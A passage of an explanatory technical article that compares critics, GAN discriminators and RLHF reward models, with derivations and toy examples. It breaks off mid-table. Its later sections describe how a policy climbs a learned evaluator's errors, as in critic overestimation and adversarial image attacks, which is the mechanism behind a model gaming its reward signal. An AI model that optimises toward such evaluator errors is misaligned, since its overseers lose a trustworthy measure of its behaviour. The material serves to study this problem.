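# Critics trained for accuracy and discriminators trained to oppose: how learned evaluators relate to the policies they train

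## How critics, discriminators and reward models are trained

In machine learning, developers often train one neural network on scores from another. The first network is the policy, which produces actions, images or text and is usually called the generator in work on image generation. The second is a learned evaluator. Three families of methods use this arrangement. Actor-critic methods train robots and game-playing programs, and their evaluator, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images and other data, and their evaluator, the discriminator, estimates whether a sample is real or generated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes language models, and its evaluator, the reward model, predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

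*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) formally sets out the similar structure of GANs and actor-critic methods. The similarity does not settle whether policy and evaluator work against each other, as a GAN's generator and discriminator do, in actor-critic methods or in training with a reward model.

### Returns, policies and values

In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state $s_t$ at each step $t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, worked with simulated physics tasks in which the state could be a set of joint angles and the action a set of torques at those joints. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards:

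$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, with network weights $\theta$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy, written $\mu_\theta(s)$, always gives the same action in the same state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both functions depend on the policy, so their correct values change when the policy changes.

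A generator is a function $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. A language model trained with RLHF fits the reinforcement learning scheme if we treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole completion $y$ as one action, with a single reward at the end.

### The three losses

Training adjusts a network's weights so that a number, the loss, goes down. The critic learns by regression. With $\phi$ for its weights, its loss is the average squared gap between its prediction and a target $y_t$:

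$$L_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - y_t\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the agent's experience. Liu's *Actor-Critic Methods* gives three choices of target. The Monte Carlo target is the return the agent went on to collect. It is right on average but noisy, and the agent knows it only after the later rewards have come in. The bootstrapped target, $r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$, adds one observed reward to the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. It varies less, but it includes any error in that prediction. An n-step target uses several observed rewards, then the critic's prediction for the state that follows them.

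Critics are often described as "fitted to real returns", which is therefore exactly true for Monte Carlo targets but only partly true for bootstrapped ones. Lillicrap and colleagues used a bootstrapped target to train the action-value critic in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They found the direct implementation unstable in many environments because the network being trained also computed its own targets. They instead computed the targets with separate copies of the critic and the policy, whose weights slowly followed those of the originals.

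A discriminator $D$ is an ordinary binary classifier, as Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, points out. Each step of training uses a batch of real samples with the label 1 and a batch of generated samples with the label 0. The loss is the cross-entropy between those labels and the discriminator's output, which is the probability that a sample is real:

$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

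Here $x \sim p_{\text{data}}$ means that $x$ is a sample of real data. The left-hand term shrinks as $D$ moves towards 1 on real samples, and the right-hand term shrinks as $D$ moves towards 0 on generated ones. The labels 1 and 0 record a sample's provenance, not its quality, so even a flawless generated photograph is labelled 0.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. If $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples, it is

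$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

A GAN discriminator should score an image 0.75 if the image is three times as likely under the data as under the generator. If the generator comes to match the data, the correct score for every image is 0.5. The correct score for the same image therefore depends on what the generator currently produces. GAN-style discriminators can also be trained on behaviour. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe methods that train a discriminator to distinguish a policy's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations and recover a reward from the trained discriminator.

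The reward model learns from comparisons. A person sees two completions of the same prompt $x$ and picks one; call the chosen completion $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\psi(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\psi(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\psi(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\left(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\right)$$

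Here $r_\psi$ is the reward model with weights $\psi$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_\psi(x,y_c)}$ gives the right-hand form. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\right)\right]$$

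If the chosen completion scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a single score has no absolute meaning. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects.

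In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this loss to one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They likened the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

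The reward model's loss is mathematically closer to the discriminator's than to the critic's, since the reward model's and discriminator's losses are both cross-entropies over a yes-or-no label. The labels are quite different, though, because in RLHF the label records which of two outputs a person preferred, and both outputs may have come from the same policy.

### Three ways for a policy to use an evaluator

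Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample an action, measure how well it did and make it more or less likely. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on RLHF, the change to the policy's weights is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the number $\Psi_t$ sets the size and sign of the step along it.

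An evaluator can serve as a baseline in this formula. Then $\Psi_t = G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$, the observed return minus the return that the critic expected from that state. The critic's prediction reduces noise and, on average, has no effect on the direction of the update. For any baseline $b(s)$ that ignores the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

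because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The guarantee needs full observed returns. Many implementations use a bootstrapped estimate in place of $G_t$, and at that point the critic's errors do enter the update.

An evaluator can also supply $\Psi_t$ itself, as a score on the sampled output. In RLHF, for example, the language model generates a completion, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that completion accordingly. Some RLHF algorithms add a value network as a baseline, but the returns it predicts are computed from reward-model scores. Actor-critic methods also use an evaluator as a score when they replace the true $Q$ in the policy gradient formula with an estimate. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) note in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this substitution can bias the update.

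The remaining use treats the evaluator as a differentiable function. The algorithm asks how the score would change if the output changed slightly, and passes the answer back into the policy by the chain rule. For a deterministic policy and an action-value critic this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

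where $J$ is the policy's expected return. Lillicrap and colleagues train the policy in DDPG this way, and standard GAN training does the same with $D(G(z))$ in place of $Q$. The method relies on the slope of the evaluator, while the critic's loss only penalises errors in its height. A critic can predict returns almost perfectly at the actions in its data and still slope the wrong way between or beyond them. Silver and colleagues warn that the gradient of an approximate critic may not be an uphill direction at all. One of their two conditions for a critic that leaves the true gradient intact is that its weights minimise the squared error of the slope, which the usual loss does not measure.

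Gradients can only flow through outputs that vary smoothly, so a GAN generator trained with standard backpropagation cannot have discrete outputs, as Goodfellow notes. Text consists of discrete tokens, which is one reason RLHF samples completions and scores them.

A small example shows what information the policy receives in each case. Suppose the task has one step, the action is a number $a$, and the true return is $R(a) = 4a - a^2$, which peaks at 4 when $a = 2$. The evaluator was trained only on the returns at $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, which are 0 and 3, and it learned the line $Q(a) = 3a$, which fits both points exactly. The policy is now centred on $a = 3$ and samples two actions, 2.5 and 3.5, whose true returns are 3.75 and 1.75.

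| Use of the evaluator | What reaches the policy | Slope the policy follows |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (a badly wrong constant, 5) | Real returns minus 5: −1.25 and −3.25 | −2, back towards the peak |
| Score | The line's values: 7.5 and 10.5 | +3, away from the peak |
| Gradient | The line's slope at $a = 3$ | +3, away from the peak |

For the baseline and score rows, the slope is the sum of each number times its action's signed distance from 3, divided by the sum of the squared distances. With the correct average return, 2.75, as the baseline, the slope is still −2. The wrong baseline makes both actions less likely, but it lowers the probability of action 3.5 more. When the evaluator supplies the score or the gradient, the policy never learns from the real returns, and it keeps moving up a line that predicts a return of 12 at $a = 4$, where the true return is 0.

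When the action is a single number, scores and gradients push the policy equally hard. They differ in how much information they convey. For an image with a million pixel values, a score is one number for the whole image, while a gradient is a million numbers, one for each value. Goodfellow observes that a discriminator that gives the generator this much information looks more like a teacher than an opponent, though he adds that this view had not changed the mathematics.

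### Three questions about any evaluator

Learned evaluators differ in what they are fitted to, whether training keeps updating them while the policy learns, and how the policy uses them. These differences exist even among methods with the same name, as the table shows for five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fitted to | Updated while the policy learns? | Used as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with Monte Carlo returns | Observed returns | Yes | Baseline |
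| Critic in DDPG | Observed reward plus a predicted value | Yes | Gradient |
| GAN discriminator | Provenance labels | Yes | Gradient |
| Reward model of Christiano and colleagues | Human comparisons | Yes | Score |
| Reward model in the basic RLHF recipe for language models | Human comparisons | No | Score |

The column on updating distinguishes a co-trained evaluator, which keeps learning from the policy's current outputs, from a frozen one. In the numerical example, the line predicts a return of 9 at $a = 3$, but a single observed return there would be 3, and a co-trained evaluator would have to lower its prediction. A frozen evaluator never receives such corrective data, which consists of true outcomes or judgments for the outputs that the policy now produces.

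### Adversarial objective and adversarial pressure

In one of its two senses, "adversarial" describes a training objective in which one network's loss falls when the other does worse. The original GAN is a clear example. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the generator as minimising the same value that the discriminator maximises.

Most GANs depart from that formula, because a discriminator that confidently rejects a sample leaves the generator almost no gradient. At $D = 0.01$, $\log(1-D)$ changes at a rate of only 0.01 with respect to the discriminator's raw score. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which changes at a rate of 0.99. The losses then no longer sum to zero, but they still conflict, because the discriminator lowers its loss by pushing $D(G(z))$ towards 0 and the generator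 lowers its loss by pushing it towards 1.

Actor-critic training also pairs a minimisation with a maximisation, as a GAN does, but the actor and critic optimise different quantities. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) gives the usual objectives, in which the critic minimises its squared prediction error and the actor maximises the critic's output. A critic that correctly predicts a return of 100 has the same loss, zero, as one that correctly predicts a return of 0, so the critic's loss does not fall when the policy does badly. The actor's objective contains no term for the critic's error.

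Adversarial pressure exists when one network's optimisation moves towards another's errors. This can happen without any conflict between their losses, and conflicting losses do not guarantee it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the real data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely in small steps. In that case the objectives are opposed throughout, but the discriminator has no errors for the generator to find.

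The numerical example has the reverse combination, in which the evaluator is fitted only for accuracy but its error can push the policy towards a lower true return. The evaluator's score is the true return plus an error, $Q(a) = R(a) + e(a)$, with $e(a) = a^2 - a$, and a policy that climbs $Q$ cannot distinguish the two terms. Near $a = 1$, the true return contributes 2 of the score's slope of 3. At $a = 3$, the true return has a slope of −2 and the error has a slope of 5, so the score still has a slope of 3, but all of the upward push comes from the error.

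## The case that a critic trained for accuracy does not oppose the policy

On one view, actor-critic training is cooperative because the critic lowers its loss by predicting more accurately, and accurate predictions help the policy improve. Progress in one network therefore does not come at the other's expense. Pfau and Vinyals describe the losses of the actor and critic as complementary. They treat this as the normal case and try to explain why GANs behave adversarially.

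### Why GANs become adversarial

The explanation starts from a reinforcement learning task in which actor-critic training becomes GAN training. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one. The reward is 1 if the image shown is real and 0 if it is the actor's. The critic receives only that image and predicts the reward, so its prediction is the probability that the image is real, which is what a discriminator outputs.

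A few adjustments make the match exact. The actor must not see the real image, since it could then copy it. The critic's loss must be cross-entropy instead of squared error, though the same correct predictions minimise both. The gradient that reaches the actor needs rescaling, and the actor's weights must stay fixed in rounds that show a real image.

In this task the random choice alone decides the reward. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the actor draws, so "the true policy gradient is always zero" (Pfau and Vinyals). The critic cannot learn this from examples of images and rewards, because the examples do not show what caused the reward.

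Suppose that 80% of real images are sharp, but only 20% of the actor's are. Sharpness then predicts reward, so an accurate critic scores sharp images 0.8 and blurry ones 0.2. The actor responds by producing more sharp images. Its average reward does not rise, because all its images earn 0, whether sharp or blurry. When the critic trains on these new images, it lowers its score for sharp ones.

The table compares this with an ordinary task in which a sharp image earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a blurry one with probability 0.2.

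| Share of the actor's images that are sharp | GAN task: correct scores (sharp, blurry) | GAN task: average reward | Ordinary task: correct scores (sharp, blurry) | Ordinary task: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.44, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the top row the two critics are identical. When the actor moves towards sharpness, the ordinary critic's predictions prove correct and its scores don't change. In the GAN task the same move makes the critic's scores wrong, and if the actor overshoots to 100%, blurry images score higher instead. Pfau and Vinyals conclude that the two networks' updates, which would ideally be orthogonal, become adversarial.

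This chase requires both a reward that the actor cannot affect and real images, whose features correlate with a reward they did not cause. If the critic trained only on the actor's own images, every reward would be 0, the critic would learn to predict 0 everywhere, and the actor would have no gradient to follow. A critic in an ordinary task is in a better position because the actions in its data caused the rewards that followed.

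### What a discriminator is accurate about

The discriminator in the GAN example is always accurate. Its scores of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.44 for sharp images are each the correct probability at that moment, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the scores match those probabilities. A critic and a discriminator therefore differ in what they predict, not in whether they are trained for accuracy. A critic predicts the consequences of an action, which the policy can improve by acting differently, whereas a discriminator predicts who made an image, which the generator cannot change by altering the image.

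In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) object that standard GANs train the discriminator to treat generated data as negative throughout training, although the samples improve and may at times look more realistic than real data. They instead treat generated samples as unlabelled, so that a sample can count as positive or negative depending on its quality. They report that their system, PUGAN, performs as well as or better than more sophisticated ways of stabilising the discriminator. This fits the idea that labelling samples by their source contributes to the instability, but the evidence is indirect, since changing the labels also changes the gradients in other ways.

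Critics and discriminators also differ in how well they learn from old data. Reinforcement learning systems often keep a replay buffer, a store of past actions and rewards, and train the critic on it. Pfau and Vinyals call such buffers very effective in reinforcement learning, but when they stored earlier generated images for a GAN's discriminator, they could not obtain correct samples even for simple distributions. They do not explain the failure, but a likely reason is that a discriminator's correct scores change with the generator, so old images are outdated training data. In a one-step task, by contrast, an action's old reward is still evidence of what the action earns now.

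### A toy actor-critic pair and a toy GAN

Two small systems of equations show what this difference does to training. In the actor-critic pair, the action is a number $a$ and the reward is $-(a-1)^2$, which is highest at $a = 1$. The true slope of the reward at $a$ is $-2(a-1)$. The critic is a straight line around the current action, with slope $w$. The policy moves at a speed equal to the critic's slope, and the critic's slope moves towards the true one at a rate set by $k$:

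$$a' = w, \qquad w' = k\left(-2(a-1) - w\right)$$

The prime means the rate of change over training time. Gradient descent on the squared error gives the critic's equation if the policy tries actions slightly above and below $a$ and the critic fits a line to their rewards. The constant $k$ grows with the critic's learning rate and the variance of those trial actions, so $k$ would be zero if the policy never varied its action.

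Differentiating the left-hand equation and substituting the other gives

$$a'' + k\,a' + 2k\,(a-1) = 0$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The term $2k(a-1)$ pulls the action back towards 1, and $k\,a'$ slows it down. Trying the solution $a - 1 = e^{xt}$, where $t$ is time, turns this into

$$x^2 + kx + 2k = 0, \qquad x = \frac{-k \pm \sqrt{k^2 - 8k}}{2}$$

The two values of $x$ are the eigenvalues of the system. A negative real part means the distance from the optimum shrinks, and an imaginary part means the system oscillates as it does so. The real parts are negative for every $k > 0$, so the system always converges. With $k = 1$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.5 \pm 1.32i$, and the action oscillates as it approaches the optimum. The oscillation disappears when $k$ is 8 or more. With $k = 100$ the slower eigenvalue is $-2.04$, close to the $-2$ that the policy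 would have if it followed the true slope directly.

In the toy GAN, every real data point is the number 0 and the generator always outputs a single number, now called $t$. The discriminator gives a number $x$ the raw score $px$. Whatever $p$ is, the real data scores 0, so training can only change the score of the generated sample, $pt$, which the discriminator lowers and the generator raises:

$$t' = p, \qquad p' = -t$$

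Combining the two gives $t'' = -t$, the equation of a frictionless spring. The eigenvalues are $\pm i$, with no real part. Since $t^2 + p^2$ is constant, the pair circles the solution forever at a fixed distance.

| Pair | Effect of the evaluator's slope on the policy's speed | Effect of the policy's position on the slope | Effect of the slope on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | $+1$ | $-2k$ | $-k$ |
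| GAN | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

In both pairs, a positive slope moves the policy up, and the policy's upward movement then pushes the slope down. Both pairs can therefore show the same pattern, in which the evaluator's slope reverses after the policy overshoots. In the actor-critic pair, however, the reversal comes from the shape of the reward. At $a = 1.5$ the true slope is $-1$, and the critic's slope moves towards that value because it is accurate. In the GAN, the reversal comes from the discriminator's objective, which is to lower the score of whatever the generator produces.

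The right-hand column contains the damping. Suppose each policy is at its solution while the evaluator still has a slope of 0.5. At $a = 1$ the true slope is 0, so the regression term shrinks the critic's slope at a rate of $0.5k$. At $t = 0$ the discriminator's slope does not change, and the generator moves away from the correct answer at full speed.

### How far the toy GAN represents real ones

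The toy GAN is a special case of the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin use to study instability in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). They allow a general loss function $f$ and find eigenvalues of $\pm f'(0)\,i$, where $f'(0)$ is the slope of the loss at zero. This slope is $1$ for the toy GAN and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for the original GAN loss. With finite learning steps and simultaneous updates, the distance from the solution grows at every step, whatever the learning rate, instead of staying constant as it would on a circle. With a step size of 0.1, the toy GAN's distance grows by 0.5% per step, or 64% after 100 steps. For the actor-critic pair with $k = 1$ and the same step size, the distance shrinks by about 4% per step on average.

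Mescheder and colleagues gave the two networks separate timescales and found that a faster discriminator does not make the Dirac-GAN converge. The discriminator has no best slope unless the generator is already correct. A generated sample at 0.001 is still fake, so a steeper slope always separates it better from the real data at 0. When the sample crosses to $-0.001$, the preferred direction reverses. The critic's best slope, by contrast, is only $-0.002$ at $a = 1.001$ and shrinks to 0 as the action approaches the optimum.

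Two findings limit how much anyone can conclude from the contrast. Damping can be added to a GAN without making its objectives any less opposed. One method adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}p^2$ to the discriminator's loss, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. Mescheder and colleagues' eigenvalues for this version solve

$$x^2 + \gamma x + f'(0)^2 = 0$$

With $\gamma = k$ and $f'(0)^2 = 2k$, this is the actor-critic equation. Another method, instance noise, adds random noise to the samples. With the original GAN loss, it damps the Dirac-GAN in proportion to the noise variance; similarly, the variance of the trial actions sets $k$ for the critic. Convergence therefore does not prove that an evaluator cooperates with the policy it trains.

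Not all unregularised GANs cycle. According to Mescheder and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that GAN training converges near the solution if the real and generated data both have smooth probability densities and some further conditions hold. The Dirac-GAN violates the smoothness assumption because all its data sits at one point. Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images may violate it too, since they probably occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. In their experiments on images, unregularised GANs quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output, while a gradient penalty on real data made training stable.

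An actor-critic pair can also come close to endless cycling if its critic learns slowly. With $k = 0.01$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.005 \pm 0.14i$, and each full swing is about 80% as wide as the one before. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, identify eigenvalues with no real part or a large imaginary part as the two causes of poor GAN convergence. A pair with a slow critic has a mild form of the same problem, although neither network's loss rewards the other's failure.

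### Baselines leave the average update unchanged

The toy equations assume a critic whose slope approaches the true one. A critic that serves only as a baseline does not need an accurate slope, because a baseline's errors cancel out of the average update. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) show in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that these errors also cancel when a learned critic replaces the true action values. Adding any function of the state to the critic's estimates does not change the average update, though it can greatly affect the variance.

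The policy centred on $a = 3$ shows both effects. The true return is 3.75 at $a = 2.5$ and 1.75 at $a = 3.5$. The table gives the slope that the policy would estimate from one sampled action.

| Baseline | Estimate from action 2.5 | Estimate from action 3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 (correct) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −6.5 | −2 |
| 100 | 192.5 | −196.5 | −2 |

The policy cannot exploit an error in the baseline, because no choice of action lets the error raise the average update. The error can still ruin training by adding noise. With a baseline of 100, the policy would need about 38,000 samples to reduce the standard error of its slope estimate to 1.

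This protection disappears when a bootstrapped estimate replaces the full observed return, because the update then includes the critic's value of the next state, which depends on the action. If the critic overvalues one state by 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, any action that leads there appears 9 points better than it is, and the policy shifts towards it. The cancellation also offers no protection when the policy and the critic share network layers, as they do in some implementations, because the critic's loss then changes the policy's weights directly.

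### Critics whose errors cancel

A critic can also replace the true action values in the policy gradient without distorting it, if it meets two conditions from Sutton and colleagues. With $f_w(s,a)$ for the critic and $w$ now for all its weights, the critic must have settled at a point where small changes to its weights no longer reduce the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\right)\nabla_w f_w(s,a)\right] = 0$$

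The average runs over the states and actions that the current policy produces. The critic must also be compatible with the policy, which means that

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the first condition gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = 0$$

The left side is all the error that the critic adds to the policy gradient, and it equals zero. The critic's estimates may be badly wrong, but their error is orthogonal to every direction in which the policy's weights can move. Pfau and Vinyals refer to this property when they say that the actor's and critic's updates would ideally be orthogonal.

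For the policy centred on 3, a compatible critic is a line that passes through zero at $a = 3$. Fitted to the returns 3.75 and 1.75, the line is $f(a) = -2(a-3)$. It predicts 1 and −1, so both predictions are 2.75 too low, but the slope of −2 is exactly right. As Sutton and colleagues point out, the critic has to get the relative values of actions right within each state, not their absolute values. The line $Q(a) = 3a$ had an equally suitable shape, but it pushed the same policy away from the peak because its data came from $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, and the policy had since moved away from those actions.

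The theorem thus narrows what "trained for accuracy" has to mean. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021) make a related argument in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* about learned models of the environment, which predict the next state instead of the return. No such model is completely accurate, and one trained only to predict may use its capacity on details that do not affect the decision, such as the movement of leaves when a self-driving car has to decide whether to stop. They train the model to reduce the error in the policy gradient instead, and in an environment with finitely many states their method outperformed conventional training when the model's capacity was limited. Their result concerns environment models, but training a critic that is too small to represent the true values involves the same choice about where to be accurate.

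A compatible critic would be useless in a GAN. The true policy gradient in Pfau and Vinyals's GAN task is zero, so a critic that reproduced it exactly would give the generator no direction. They write that "we would generally prefer our GANs to be adversarial than compatible". The generator learns from an association between features and reward, which would be a mistake if the critic were meant to estimate cause and effect.

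Deep networks rarely satisfy either condition. Sutton and colleagues report a remark by Tsitsiklis that a critic may be able to meet the compatibility condition only if it is linear in the policy's gradient features, the components of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Such a critic has one weight for every weight in the policy and no hidden layers of its own. A typical deep critic is a separate network with its own features. It takes a few gradient steps between policy updates instead of training to convergence, and with a replay buffer it trains partly on actions from older policies. Its error can therefore bias the policy gradient, and the theorem does not limit the size of that bias.

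### Convergence when the critic learns faster

Sutton and colleagues use the exact gradient to prove that training converges. They assume that the critic meets both conditions at every policy update, rewards are bounded, and the policy varies smoothly with its weights. The policy's step sizes must also shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. The gradient of the true return then tends to zero, so the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it.

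Waiting for the critic to settle before each policy update takes a lot of computation. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis let both networks learn at once, but the critic's steps grow larger relative to the actor's over time. Step sizes of $n^{-0.6}$ for the critic and $n^{-1}$ for the actor at update $n$ satisfy their conditions. The critic's step is then about 16 times the actor's after a thousand updates and about 250 times after a million. Eventually the policy changes so slowly relative to the critic that the critic's weights track the values they would reach if the policy stopped changing. In the toy pair, raising $k$ has the same effect, and the policy's movement approaches direct ascent on the true reward.

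The critic in Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof uses temporal-difference learning, which can mix observed rewards with the critic's own predictions. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the mixture, and at $\lambda = 1$ the critic relies on observed rewards alone. In that case, they prove that the policy gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero during training. For smaller $\lambda$, the critic relies more on its own predictions, and the error in the direction that the policy follows is at most proportional to $1 - \lambda$. The proof then guarantees that the gradient comes within a chosen distance of zero only if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1.

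The proof also assumes a linear critic whose features include the policy's gradient features. Every action must keep a positive probability, and every policy that training might produce must return the system to the same region of states at a guaranteed minimum rate. This last condition rules out, for instance, a policy that drives a robot into a corner it never leaves. Konda and Tsitsiklis call the general form of the condition one of their most restrictive assumptions.

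Some of these requirements can be relaxed. *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* proves convergence with both networks learning on the same timescale, but only to a neighbourhood of controllable size around a solution. The toy pair converges exactly for every $k > 0$, but it has only one action, a smooth reward and a critic that can always represent the correct slope.

DDPG, the deep actor-critic method of Lillicrap and colleagues, falls outside all three results. The policy follows the critic's gradient, so the protection for baselines does not apply. The critic is a nonlinear network, it learns from a replay buffer, and its targets include its own predictions. Pfau and Vinyals limit their claim of cooperation here. They accept that a policy trained on an incorrect value function can develop problems like those of GANs, because it may never explore enough for the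 critic to learn better values. In terms of the toy pair, the policy's own behaviour reduces $k$ and removes the damping. Researchers have since measured systematic overestimation in deep critics, so training with these methods may not reach the ideal that the theorems describe.

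## The case that a policy exploiting the critic's errors makes the relation adversarial anyway

The measurements of overestimation support a rival view, that the relation is adversarial if the policy optimises towards the critic's errors, even if the critic's loss rewards accuracy. In DDPG, the policy is trained to maximise the critic's output, errors included, so training pushes it towards actions that the critic overrates just as it does towards good actions.

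### One optimiser is enough

Attacks on image classifiers are the clearest precedent. An attacker slightly changes the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph, following the gradient that raises the score of a wrong label. The attack is adversarial even though the classifier was trained only to label images correctly. High accuracy on ordinary images gives limited protection. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) cites a classifier defended against such attacks that labelled 74% of ordinary images correctly, but only 43% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

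DDPG updates its policy in much the same way, by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. But the attacker keeps the change small so that the correct label stays the same, so any increase in the wrong label's score is error. In DDPG, changing the action also changes the true return, so some of the increase in the critic's score may be real.

The critic's loss can be low despite such errors because it averages over the actions in the data. Suppose a critic is exact for 999 actions and overrates the thousandth by 10 points. Its mean squared error is only 0.1, but a policy that maximises its output will choose the thousandth action unless that action is at least 10 points worse than the best one.

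### Why a policy step produces overestimation

This problem is well known in Q-learning, a method that picks the highest-scoring action from a list. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's error on each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten scores then averages 1.54. With 100 actions, it averages 2.51.

An actor-critic policy takes small steps along a gradient instead of searching a list, so it was less clear that it would produce the same bias. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does under some basic assumptions. The proof compares two updates of the same deterministic policy, both with step length $\alpha$. One follows the critic's gradient and produces $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true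 value $Q^\pi$, which is unknown during training, and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$. The critic's average estimate of the value of a policy's actions is $\hat{q}$, and the average of their true values $Q^\pi$ is $q$.

The critic's gradient is the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the critic therefore rates the policy that followed its gradient at least as highly as the other:

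$$\hat{q}(\pi_{\text{approx}}) \ge \hat{q}(\pi_{\text{true}})$$

By the same reasoning, the true gradient raises the true value fastest:

$$q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge q(\pi_{\text{approx}})$$

To join these, the proof assumes that the critic does not underestimate $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average, so that $\hat{q}(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge q(\pi_{\text{true}})$. The three inequalities then form a chain:

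$$\hat{q}(\pi_{\text{approx}}) \ge \hat{q}(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge q(\pi_{\text{approx}})$$

The critic overestimates the policy that its own gradient produced.

For example, suppose each action is a pair $(x, y)$ with a true return of $x$, and the critic predicts $x + y$. The policy starts at $(0, 0)$, where the critic is exact, and takes a step of length 0.1.

| Step | New action | Critic's estimate | True return |
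|---|---|---|---|
| Along the true gradient | (0.100, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Along the critic's gradient | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.141 | 0.071 |

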